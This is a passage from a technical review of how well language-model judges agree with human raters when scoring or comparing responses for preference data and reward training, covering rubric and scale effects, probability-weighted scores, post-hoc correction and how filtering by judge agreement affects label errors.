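| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The 21% figure therefore applies to one judge on one dataset, but every judge in the table has a higher overall correlation than within-prompt correlation. Claude Sonnet 4 has a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower within-prompt correlation, so the two measures can rank judges differently.

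Landesberg rescaled each judge's scores afterwards without changing their order. This improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the captured gain almost unchanged.

The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations was smaller when prompts differed less. On 512 mathematics problems with checkable answers, differences between prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, though the captured gain was still only about 30%.

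The within-prompt correlation is the relevant figure for training because GRPO and DPO both compare responses to the same prompt. Landesberg ran no training, so the study doesn't show whether a higher within-prompt correlation leads to a better policy. The setup closest to GRPO was a pilot in which one Llama model wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the captured gain was only 2.2%. The captured gain is very uncertain with 24 prompts, but responses from a single model tend to be alike, and judges have the most trouble with similar responses.

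### Easy pairs and close pairs

Landesberg's dataset also contained one deliberately bad response per prompt, which the main analysis left out. Adding it back raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at ordering the other four responses. Results from comparisons with human raters vary in the same way, and two recent studies are near opposite ends of the range.

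Short stories are hard to grade. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction to a shared prompt, and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. To make the votes a better measure of quality, they used only stories with at least ten upvotes and dropped pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. The winner had to be the later post, so that extra time to collect votes couldn't explain its lead. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time.

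The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the pairs, while smaller open models agreed on 56% to 60%. Models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Since these trained models were far smaller than Claude, Claude probably did worse partly because it was unfamiliar with this audience's taste, which models can learn from examples.

Even the trained reward models agreed only weakly with new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the reward models ranked them. 46 crowd workers compared the top and bottom stories for each prompt and chose the top one 56.4% of the time, which is low for stories at opposite ends of a ranking of 64. But this figure counts single readers' choices, while an upvote total combines many readers' choices. Stories by two similar models may also differ less than stories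 by hundreds of amateurs.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one of the easier tests, reports that its judge agreed with people on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Each pair answers a question from a user whose wishes are known. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy those wishes and the other to avoid them. People rated how well the responses met the user's wishes on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the first kind an average of 0.97 and the second 0.12. Annotators also flagged unsatisfactory responses, which the researchers regenerated, so few doubtful pairs can have remained.

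The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also received the list of the user's wishes. Its scores were less extreme than people's, with averages of 0.86 and 0.39, but a gap that wide makes a reversed order unlikely. It reversed the human order on nine pairs and tied on 62. Excluding ties raises agreement to 99.7%.

Reward models that didn't see the user's wishes did much worse on the same pairs, and their best result in any subject area was 75.94%. So the 97.5% shows that a mid-sized model can check responses against a list it is given, but not how well it would judge two responses that both satisfy most of the list. A well-trained policy will produce many such responses.

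### The right order at the wrong level

A judge can also rank responses much as people do but give them far higher scores. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. Their reward combines judges that look at the rendered page with a program that tries out its controls. The CogEvol team collected human ratings of 128 pages and found a Spearman correlation of 0.749 between the reward and the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25.

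This generosity matters less for GRPO than for a filter with a fixed threshold. The correlation of 0.749 calls for more caution, because the 128 pages came from eight prompts and two models of very different strength, with eight pages for each combination. Some of the correlation may reflect the difference between the strong and weak models, or between easy and hard prompts. During training, the reward has to rank eight pages by the same model for the same prompt, and *CogEvol* reports no correlation within such groups. The paper also refers to "the rater" in the singular, so the human ratings may come from one person.

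Some of the disagreement between the reward and the rater was deliberate. The reward gives zero to any page that doesn't respond to input, however good it looks. It gave zero to 18 pages, and the rater gave 13 of those some credit for the parts that worked. The team accepts these disagreements because a policy that got partial credit for unresponsive pages would learn to make them.

### Agreement for different reasons

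Two raters can agree on most pairs while giving weight to different features of the answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines this in scientific answers that cite papers. The study used 12,249 pairs from SciArena, where researchers had chosen the better answer, and 169 pairs from a smaller dataset, ResearchQA. Four open models judged the same pairs, with the answers shown in both orders. A regression estimated how much each feature of an answer shifted the choice when the other features were held constant.

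On SciArena, people preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but contained fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Variety had a larger effect when language models were the judges, raising the chance by 5.2 to 7.5 points. The effect of extra citations varied by judge, lowering the chance by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, but having no clear effect with two of the general models.

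On ResearchQA, people penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list by about 10 points. None of the four judges showed as strong an effect, which may be partly because the human raters could open the cited sources and the judges could not. But when Hou and colleagues shuffled the words in the references' titles or changed their years, all four judges became less likely to choose the altered answer. They reacted more to wrong past years than to future years, even though future years are impossible.

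Three of the four judges favoured longer answers on both datasets. People showed no clear length preference on SciArena, but on ResearchQA they showed a 21.4-point preference for longer answers, stronger than any judge's. Testing only on SciArena would therefore suggest that the judges overvalue length, while testing only on ResearchQA would suggest that they undervalue it. Hou and colleagues warn against choosing a judge by accuracy alone, since two judges with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different kinds of answer. A policy can exploit a consistent preference for long answers far more easily than scattered mistakes.

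### Clinicians in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) is the most detailed recent comparison with experts. It used 524 responses to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Language models wrote most of the responses, and local clinicians wrote the rest. Six other clinicians and five language-model judges scored the responses from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including medical accuracy, missing information and understanding of the local context.

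Agreement was low across the board.

| Pairs of raters | Mean Kendall's tau-b | Mean weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| A judge and a clinician | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The judges agreed with each other much more than with the clinicians. A developer who checked one judge against another would have been too confident in both. Combining judges helps only if their errors differ. The best combination that Williams and colleagues tried matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than the best single judge.

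Williams and colleagues said a judge "matched" the clinicians on a criterion, or was equivalent to them, if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score lay within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the eleven criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. These tests compare how high the scores are, so a judge that is always half a point too harsh would fail all of them even if it ranked the responses perfectly.

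Virtually every judge gave every response a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians' scores varied. Because the judges' scores didn't vary, they also couldn't be used to rank responses on this criterion, and a policy would learn nothing from a reward based on them.

The clinicians strongly favoured responses that other clinicians had written, so they were not a neutral standard either. The judges' preference for responses from their own model family was weaker or absent. Two clinicians first rated each response alone, then met under a supervisor and resolved any difference of more than one point. Williams and colleagues dropped 18 cases that stayed unresolved and kept no record of the original scores, so nobody can tell how far apart the clinicians were at first. A kappa of 0.32 can arise even for scores at most one point apart when most scores are close together,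 because chance then produces many near matches.

Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench graders give a yes-or-no judgment on whether a response meets a specific requirement that physicians wrote for that case, such as naming a dose. The Rwandan clinicians rated each response for broad qualities on a five-point scale, using knowledge of local practice that the judges' prompt did not state.

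Agreement is similarly high on well-defined tasks elsewhere in medicine. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into the same four categories and agreed on 93.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.852. When experts write down what they are looking for, a judge can largely reproduce their verdicts. Much of the low agreement in Rwanda may come from what the rubric did not specify.

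### How often people agree with each other

Disagreement among people limits how often any judge can match individual human labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people chosen at random then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always picks A agrees with the majority every time, but with a random person only 80% of the time. No judge can do better than 80% against single human labels in this case, and a developer who expects 100% will mistake that limit for a fault in the judge.

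In the example, the judge agrees with people more often than the 68% at which two people agree with each other, but only because it always picks the majority's answer. Comparing a judge with the average of several people, but people only with each other, makes the judge look better still. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of language learners' speech. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.37, which is roughly the correlation to expect between two raters. But a single rater's correlation with the average of all 80 was 0.62, because averaging removes most of the noise on one side. A judge as good as one human rater would therefore get roughly 0.37 when compared with another rater and 0.62 when compared with the average.

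*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports this error in its own data on answers to questions about culture. The judges appeared to agree with people better than people agreed with each other when the judges were measured against the average of three people. With matched comparisons, the judges' correlation was 0.418 and the human one was 0.474.

Several other studies report both figures. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six people to decide whether 90 chatbot responses broke a given rule, with two people assessing each response. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared a judge with people who assessed suggestions for improving websites and apps. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* had an eye specialist, a junior doctor and a judge rate 640 answers to patients' questions.

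| Study | Quality assessed | Judge with people (kappa) | People with each other (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Rule violations | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* | Design suggestions | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Accuracy | 0.79 and 0.75 | 0.66 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Completeness | 0.44 and 0.47 | 0.57 |
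| Williams and colleagues | Eleven clinical criteria (weighted) | 0.22 | 0.32 |

In the eye-care figures, the first number is for the specialist and the second is for the junior doctor. On accuracy, the judge agreed with each doctor better than the doctors agreed with each other, but on completeness it did worse. The raters and answers were the same in both rows, and only the question differed. A single agreement figure for a judge is therefore weak evidence about criteria the figure doesn't cover.

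The 0.48 for design suggestions measures GPT-5.4's agreement with the majority vote, while the 0.72 measures agreement between individual experts. The researchers describe the judge as reaching 67% of human agreement, but by the reasoning above, this probably overstates how close it comes. With the newer GPT-5.5 as judge, the 0.48 rose to 0.59.

One way around the mismatch is to add the judge to the panel as one more rater and see whether agreement falls. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* did this for ratings of how chatbots handle users at risk of suicide. Reliability was 0.77 among the clinicians alone and 0.76 with GPT-4o added, so by this test GPT-4o was hardly distinguishable from another clinician. Its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, again higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other.

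Disagreement among human raters can't always explain a gap between their ratings and a judge's scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. The intraclass correlation was higher, at 0.996, but it describes the average of all nine raters, not any single rater. When raters agree this closely, a large gap between their ratings and the judge's must come mainly from the judge.

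### Where a majority label is a poor standard

Sometimes several answers are reasonable, but all of these comparisons treat disagreement among people as noise around one right answer. The usual procedure reduces several human ratings to one label and counts how often the judge matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this procedure can select the wrong judge in such cases.

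Their explanation turns on what people do when they must choose one option but find more than one acceptable. Suppose 100 people decide whether a comment is toxic. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 could accept either. If f is the share of the undecided who say "yes" when forced to choose, the total share of "yes" answers is

$$0.4 + 0.4f$$

The majority label is "yes" if more than a quarter of the undecided people say "yes", and "no" if fewer do. If all of them say "no", the label is "no" even though 80 of the 100 people find "yes" reasonable. A judge that shares everyone's view of the comment but breaks the tie with "yes" is then marked wrong.

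Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every option they find reasonable, then comparing the judge with the share of raters who marked each option. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge selected by the usual procedure performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by their method.

Preference pairs can have the same problem. A rater who finds two responses equally good but can't call a tie has to pick one, and the dataset records that pick like any other. A judge then loses accuracy if it rates the two responses equally or picks the other one.

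There are good arguments for keeping the majority label anyway. DPO needs one chosen and one rejected response, and if a product has to give everyone the same answer, the one most people prefer is a sensible choice. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness, which a judge should not reproduce. Guerdan and colleagues include such lapses in their model but assume that all raters are equally prone to them.

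The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. Benchmarks commonly use three to five raters per item, but the simulations suggest that capturing the full range of opinion generally takes more than ten. They also suggest that a test of agreement with the majority works better with many items and a few raters for each. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer divides them well between items and raters.

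Even ten raters per item may be too few when raters have consistent habits, such as always being strict. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked each rater's behaviour across items instead of treating every rating as independent. With this change, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one error measure on a dataset of chatbot safety ratings. Most preference datasets have far fewer, and many have only one label per pair.

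## Experiments on the grading prompt and the number scale

A judge's agreement with people depends partly on how a developer asks for the score. To measure this effect, researchers have the judge score the same responses while changing only the prompt or only the method for converting its output into a number.

### The same items on three scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models each rate the same 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, which cover chatbot answers (MT-Bench), news summaries (SummEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), moral choices (MoralChoice), toxic language (ToxiGen) and the similarity of two sentences (STS-B). They used the intraclass correlation to compare the students' average score for each item with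 the models' average.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Judges agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10, both overall and on most benchmarks. The average gap between their scores was 11.1% of the scale on 0–5, 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10. But agreement was highest on 0–10 for MT-Bench and on 0–100 for STS-B. The effect of the scale also varied by judge, with 0–100 giving the best agreement for Mistral 7B and the worst for DeepSeek-V3.2.

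The 0–5 scale leads 0–100 by only 0.013, which is weak evidence with 150 items. The figures for single benchmarks are much less certain, because with 25 items an agreement of about 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.15. The MT-Bench exception could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also reran two of the judges at four sampling temperatures. The 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight combinations of judge and temperature, but 0–10 came last in only five.

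Some of the lower agreement on the 0–10 scale came from the human raters. The six male students agreed with each other less on 0–10 (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), while the six female students were equally consistent on both. The men's agreement with the judges fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, and the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. A different group of twelve students might have produced a smaller gap between the scales.

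Raters could also give fractional scores, such as 3.5, so the experiment compares the ranges of the scales rather than their numbers of steps. A 0–5 scale that allows only whole points may behave differently. The experiment also does not test how the scores order several responses to the same prompt, which matters most in training.

The choice of scale affected some tasks far more than others. When Li and colleagues rescaled the scores to a common range, each judge's scores on the three scales agreed almost perfectly for moral choices (0.958 on average) but much less for MT-Bench (0.740, and only 0.479 for Mistral 7B). They ran the judges at a temperature of 1, so part of this disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt.

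### Reversing and reordering the rubric

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, separated the effect of the prompt from the variation that occurs when a judge is given the same prompt twice. They reversed the numbers in a rubric, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and left the descriptions unchanged. They then subtracted the reversed scores from 6 to convert them back. Apart from the repeat variation, a judge that scores by the descriptions should give the same result with either rubric.

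GPT-4o mini gave news summaries the same score on a repeat 90.1% of the time, but only 65.2% of the time after the reversal. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal changed more scores than a repeat did in 34 of 35 cases. In 25 of them, the difference exceeded two percentage points and its confidence interval excluded zero. Six of the seven judges were most stable when they checked a summary's facts against the source article, and least stable when they graded coherence or relevance, where they had nothing to check against.

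Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each response in both directions and averaging the results, which doubles the number of calls. Averaging raised the rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, mostly by 0.01 to 0.02, and accuracy on labelled pairs in 17 of 21. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from fewer ties, since the average of two whole numbers can fall on a half point.

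The order of the descriptions also matters, and its effect varies between judges, so a prompt layout that suits one may not suit another. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the five descriptions in a rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each position. If position had no effect, a judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

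Xu and colleagues then ranked four responses to each prompt, once with the descriptions in their usual order and once by the average over ten orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position preference doesn't fully explain this, because the top response changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position preference. Many responses probably had tied or nearly tied scores, so a small shift was enough to change the winner.

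When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. A developer who adds up rubric items scored in a single call could therefore change the items' weights by accident.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the descriptions made no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the position effect by about a third. Among judges whose agreement with humans improved, averaging over three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from averaging over ten. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that scores shift with the order of the rubric and the labels used for the scores. It recommends listing the descriptions from best to worst, replacing the numbers with letters or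 Roman numerals, and showing the judge an answer that deserves full marks.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of options. For five of the six judges, the position effect was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. This is a separate argument for short scales, but it can't be used to predict how many responses will tie.

### Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

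When a language model grades a response, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or digit, and the software picks one. If the software always picks the most probable digit, it discards the other probabilities.

Suppose a judge gives a response a 10% probability of a 3, a 70% probability of a 4 and a 20% probability of a 5. It gives a second response probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. The judge writes "4" both times, so the responses tie. A program with access to the probabilities can instead calculate the expected score, which is the sum of each possible score times its probability:

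$$\hat{s} = \sum_k k \, p(k)$$

- For the first response, 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.2 = 4.1.
- For the second response, 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.8.

The program uses only the probabilities of valid scores and rescales them to add up to 1. This requires no extra calls, but the probabilities aren't available for some commercial models. For those models, a developer can sample several scores and average them, as Yuan and colleagues did with three, which gives a rougher estimate of the probability-weighted average.

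In *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024), a model trained on 4,000 human-scored responses judged pairs from RewardBench on a scale of 0 to 10. The same trained judge was 66.9% accurate with whole-number scores and 84.6% accurate with expected scores.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, made the comparison with four judges, scoring from 1 to 9 and giving half credit for ties. They also tested each judge with and without a brief explanation before the score. These are the accuracies for pointwise scoring on RewardBench:

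| Judge | Explanation, most likely score | Explanation, expected score | No explanation, most likely score | No explanation, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Including pairwise formats and a second benchmark, the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

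Nearly all of the gain from using expected scores comes from ties. When GPT-4o graded without an explanation, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and its expected scores ordered 72% of those pairs correctly. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking the ties should raise accuracy by 17% of 22 points, or 3.7 points. The measured gain was 4.0 points. On the pairs that didn't tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. The expected score therefore recovers small preferences that rounding hides, but it doesn't correct a judge that prefers the wrong response.

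A finer scale did not make the models' most likely scores more accurate. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs instead of 17%, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama 3.1 8B's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy did not improve. Models tend to reuse a few numbers, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's study. The accuracy of the expected score changed little with the scale, falling by 1.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama.

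### Asking for reasoning first

The table also shows that the three smaller judges were more accurate without an explanation, especially with expected scores. This is awkward for the recipes that have the judge write its rationale before the score. Averaged over the four judges, dropping the explanation added 6.5 points to the accuracy of the expected score and 1.4 points to that of the most likely score.

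Wang, Zhang and Choi argue that writing an explanation before scoring narrows the judge's distribution over scores, so the expected score adds little beyond the most likely score. Before the judge writes anything, it may give some probability to several scores. Once it has written that an answer contains a serious error, a low score is almost certain, even if the judge could nearly as easily have written something favourable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average spread of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

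The finding has limits. The researchers tried one short explanation prompt per format, on models that are now old, and did not average over several explanations. Averaging would restore some of the lost spread. In pairwise ranking, the smaller judges mostly did better with an explanation. On MT-Bench, Prometheus 2 fell from 75.4% with an explanation to 33.4% without one, far below guessing. Writing a page of careful reasoning on a mathematics problem is also different from writing a few sentences about tone. Still, a developer who uses a small judge for pointwise scores has good reason to test the prompt without the explanation.

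### Scores that contradict the judge's comparisons

The same judge can give response A a higher score than response B and then choose B when it compares them directly. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) checked 10,800 pairs of responses for such contradictions. They also counted a pair as contradictory if the scores tied but the comparison had a winner, or if the scores differed but the comparison was a tie.

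With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the contradiction rate was between 23% and 37%. The proposed method has the judge give a score on a 100-point scale, calculates the expected score, and converts it to the original range. The experiments also included G-Eval, an older method that adds up the scores weighted by their probabilities but doesn't rescale those probabilities to sum to 1.

| Judge | Whole-number score | G-Eval | *TrustJudge* |
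|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Most of the reduction comes from using the probabilities at all, since G-Eval reduces the rate nearly as much. In a separate breakdown for Llama 3.1 70B, expected scores on the five-point scale cut the rate to 17.08%, and the 100-point scale was slightly worse, at 17.94%.

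Fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean better scores. Expected scores almost never tie exactly, so they remove the contradictions in which tied scores met a clear preference, whether or not that preference was right. Wang, Song and colleagues also checked which method's scores were closer to reference scores that people had reviewed. On the five-point scale, their method was closer than the whole-number score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, and on the 100-point scale in 52% to 56%. An even contest would give 50%, so the gain in accuracy is much smaller than the gain in consistency. (DPO with the new scores raised two policies' length-corrected win rates by less than two points each.)

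The comparisons are not a reliable standard either, so when a score and a comparison conflict, a developer can't assume that the score is wrong. Llama 3.1 70B gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of sets of four responses, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. Llama 3.2 3B did so on 32.4%. Combining the probabilities from both orders of presentation reduced these rates to 1.9% and 8.1%.

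DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason, contradicted its own comparisons on 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. The result suggests that more reasoning does not always make a better judge, but they tested only this one early reasoning model, and current ones may be very different.

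### Fitting scores to human ratings afterwards

A developer who has some human scores can leave the judge alone and correct its output. In *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025), the judge first writes a rationale and a score as usual. A program turns the rationale into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and a regression predicts the human score:

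$$\hat{s} = \theta_1 b + \theta_2 \cdot \phi(e) + c$$

Here b is the judge's score and φ(e) is the embedding of the rationale. The regression learns the weights θ₁ and θ₂ and the constant c from human scores. If θ₁ is 1 and both θ₂ and c are 0, the formula returns the judge's score unchanged. The regression can learn, for instance, that this judge scores answers one point too high, or that people give lower scores to answers whose rationales mention repetition.

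On human ratings of summaries from 1 to 7, the squared error of the judge Prometheus fell from 6.346 to 2.626 after fitting on 859 examples, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 4.697 to 2.700. Errors also fell by more than a third on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot responses that people rated for helpfulness.

These gains look less impressive for training. The corrected Prometheus scores have a correlation of only 0.323 with the human ratings. That correlation and the remaining error imply that the variance of the human ratings is at most about 2.9. Giving every summary the average human rating would therefore produce a squared error of at most about 2.9. This would achieve around nine-tenths of the improvement, but it would be useless as a reward because every summary would get the same score.

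The rank correlations show the same pattern. On the summaries, the regression lowered Kendall's tau from 0.272 to 0.214 for Prometheus and from 0.184 to 0.128 for Llama. On HelpSteer2, it raised tau from 0.134 to 0.187 for Prometheus and from 0.160 to 0.184 for Llama. A regression of this kind suits a filter with a fixed threshold, where the level of the scores matters, but a developer who needs to rank responses should check that it hasn't made the ranking worse.

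Sahoo and colleagues also fitted a version that compares two responses. The judge scores each response separately, and the regression predicts which is better from the two scores and the difference between the embeddings of the two rationales. On OffsetBias, where the worse response is fluent but contains a deliberate error, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 78.3% for Prometheus and from 61.5% to 80.0% for Llama, with 680 training examples. The rationales evidently contained information about the errors that the scores missed. On Nectar, a set of ordinary responses ranked by GPT-4, the method gained less than a point over Prometheus's own pairwise comparisons and did worse than Llama's own (63.5% against 71.0%). Neither dataset uses human preferences as its standard, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts them.

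### Training a judge to treat scores as ordered numbers

Standard reinforcement learning for judges gives a reward of 1 if the judge writes the reference score and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference is 5, a 4 and a 1 earn the same reward, although the 4 is much closer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, replaced this with a reward based on the expected score:

$$r = -(\hat{s} - s^*)^2 + \lambda \log p(s^*)$$

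The first part penalizes the squared distance between the expected score ŝ and the reference score s*. The second, weighted by λ, rewards putting high probability on the reference score. For each response, the judge writes several rationales, and training makes the ones that led to better expected scores more likely. Training also adjusts the score probabilities directly, which is possible because the reference score is known.

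The researchers started from judges already trained to predict scores and tested the resulting models on four benchmarks. They report the average correlation between the models' scores and the reference scores across the benchmarks.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard reward | *REAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.626 | not run | 0.710 |

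A control experiment with Mistral 7B shows that the method depends on using the expected score. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the judge a squared-error reward based on the whole number it wrote. This reward penalises a 1 more than a 4 when the correct score is 5, yet the judge's correlation was only 0.634, no better than with the standard reward. By this stage the judge often writes the correct number after every rationale, so all the rationales earn the same reward and training can't favour any of them. With expected scores, a rationale that leads to 4.99 earns more than one that leads to 4.70, even though the judge writes "5" after both.

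Without this training, taking the expected score after a rationale made little difference. It raised the average correlation from 0.436 to 0.437 for untrained Qwen3 8B and from 0.512 to 0.521 for a briefly trained Mistral 7B. Such small gains would be expected if written reasoning narrows the distribution of scores.

For the two smaller models, *REAL* lost its lead over TRACT, a method that trains on expected scores without reinforcement learning, on the one test set drawn from the same source as the training data. *REAL* raised the correlation of Qwen3 8B from 0.843 to 0.920, but TRACT reached 0.949. Mistral 7B, which had already been trained with TRACT, fell from 0.939 to 0.932. Some of the reference scores come from GPT-4 rather than people, so part of the gain may be better imitation of GPT-4. All of these correlations are over whole benchmarks, not within prompts.

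## What an agreement filter does to label errors: a calculation

The number of wrong labels an agreement filter removes depends on how accurate the people and the judge are, and on whether they make the same mistakes. The calculation in this section illustrates this with invented round numbers.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, each labelled by one person. A label is right if it names the response that most careful raters would choose. The human label is right with probability h, and the judge scores the right response higher with probability a. Assume for now that the judge never gives a tie and is no more likely to be wrong on the pairs that people got wrong than on the others.

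### What removal keeps

With only two responses to choose from, two wrong verdicts always name the same response. The filter therefore keeps a pair if the person and the judge are both right or both wrong:

$$\text{share kept} = ha + (1-h)(1-a)$$

$$\text{accuracy of kept labels} = \frac{ha}{ha + (1-h)(1-a)}$$

With h = 0.75 and a = 0.70, the 1,000 pairs divide as follows:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
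|---|---|---|
| Human label right | 525 kept | 225 removed |
| Human label wrong | 175 removed | 75 kept |

The filter keeps 600 of the 1,000 pairs and raises the share of correct labels from 75% to 87.5%. But more than half of the 400 pairs it removes had correct labels.

Under these assumptions, any judge that does better than guessing raises the accuracy of the kept labels, even if it is less accurate than the people. Ties would reduce the amount of data further. With GPT-5's scores from Landesberg's study, a strict filter could keep at most about a third of the pairs.

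*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011) analysed this trade-off for older classifiers, separating the risk of discarding good labels from the risk of keeping bad ones. With several filters, a developer can trade one risk for the other. If two independent judges are each right 70% of the time, deleting a pair when either judge disputes it leaves 390 pairs with 94.2% accuracy, while deleting it only when both dispute it leaves 810 pairs with 84.3% accuracy. Brodley and Friedl recommend the second kind of rule, which discards fewer good labels, when data is scarce.

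Are 600 cleaner pairs worth more than 1,000 noisier ones? Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a rough way to compare them. They studied a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate ε of randomly flipped labels. To guarantee the same quality of policy, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. Dividing by that factor converts each dataset into an equivalent number of clean pairs:

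- All 1,000 pairs, with 25% wrong labels, are worth 250 clean pairs.
- The 600 pairs left after removal, with 12.5% wrong labels, are worth about 338.
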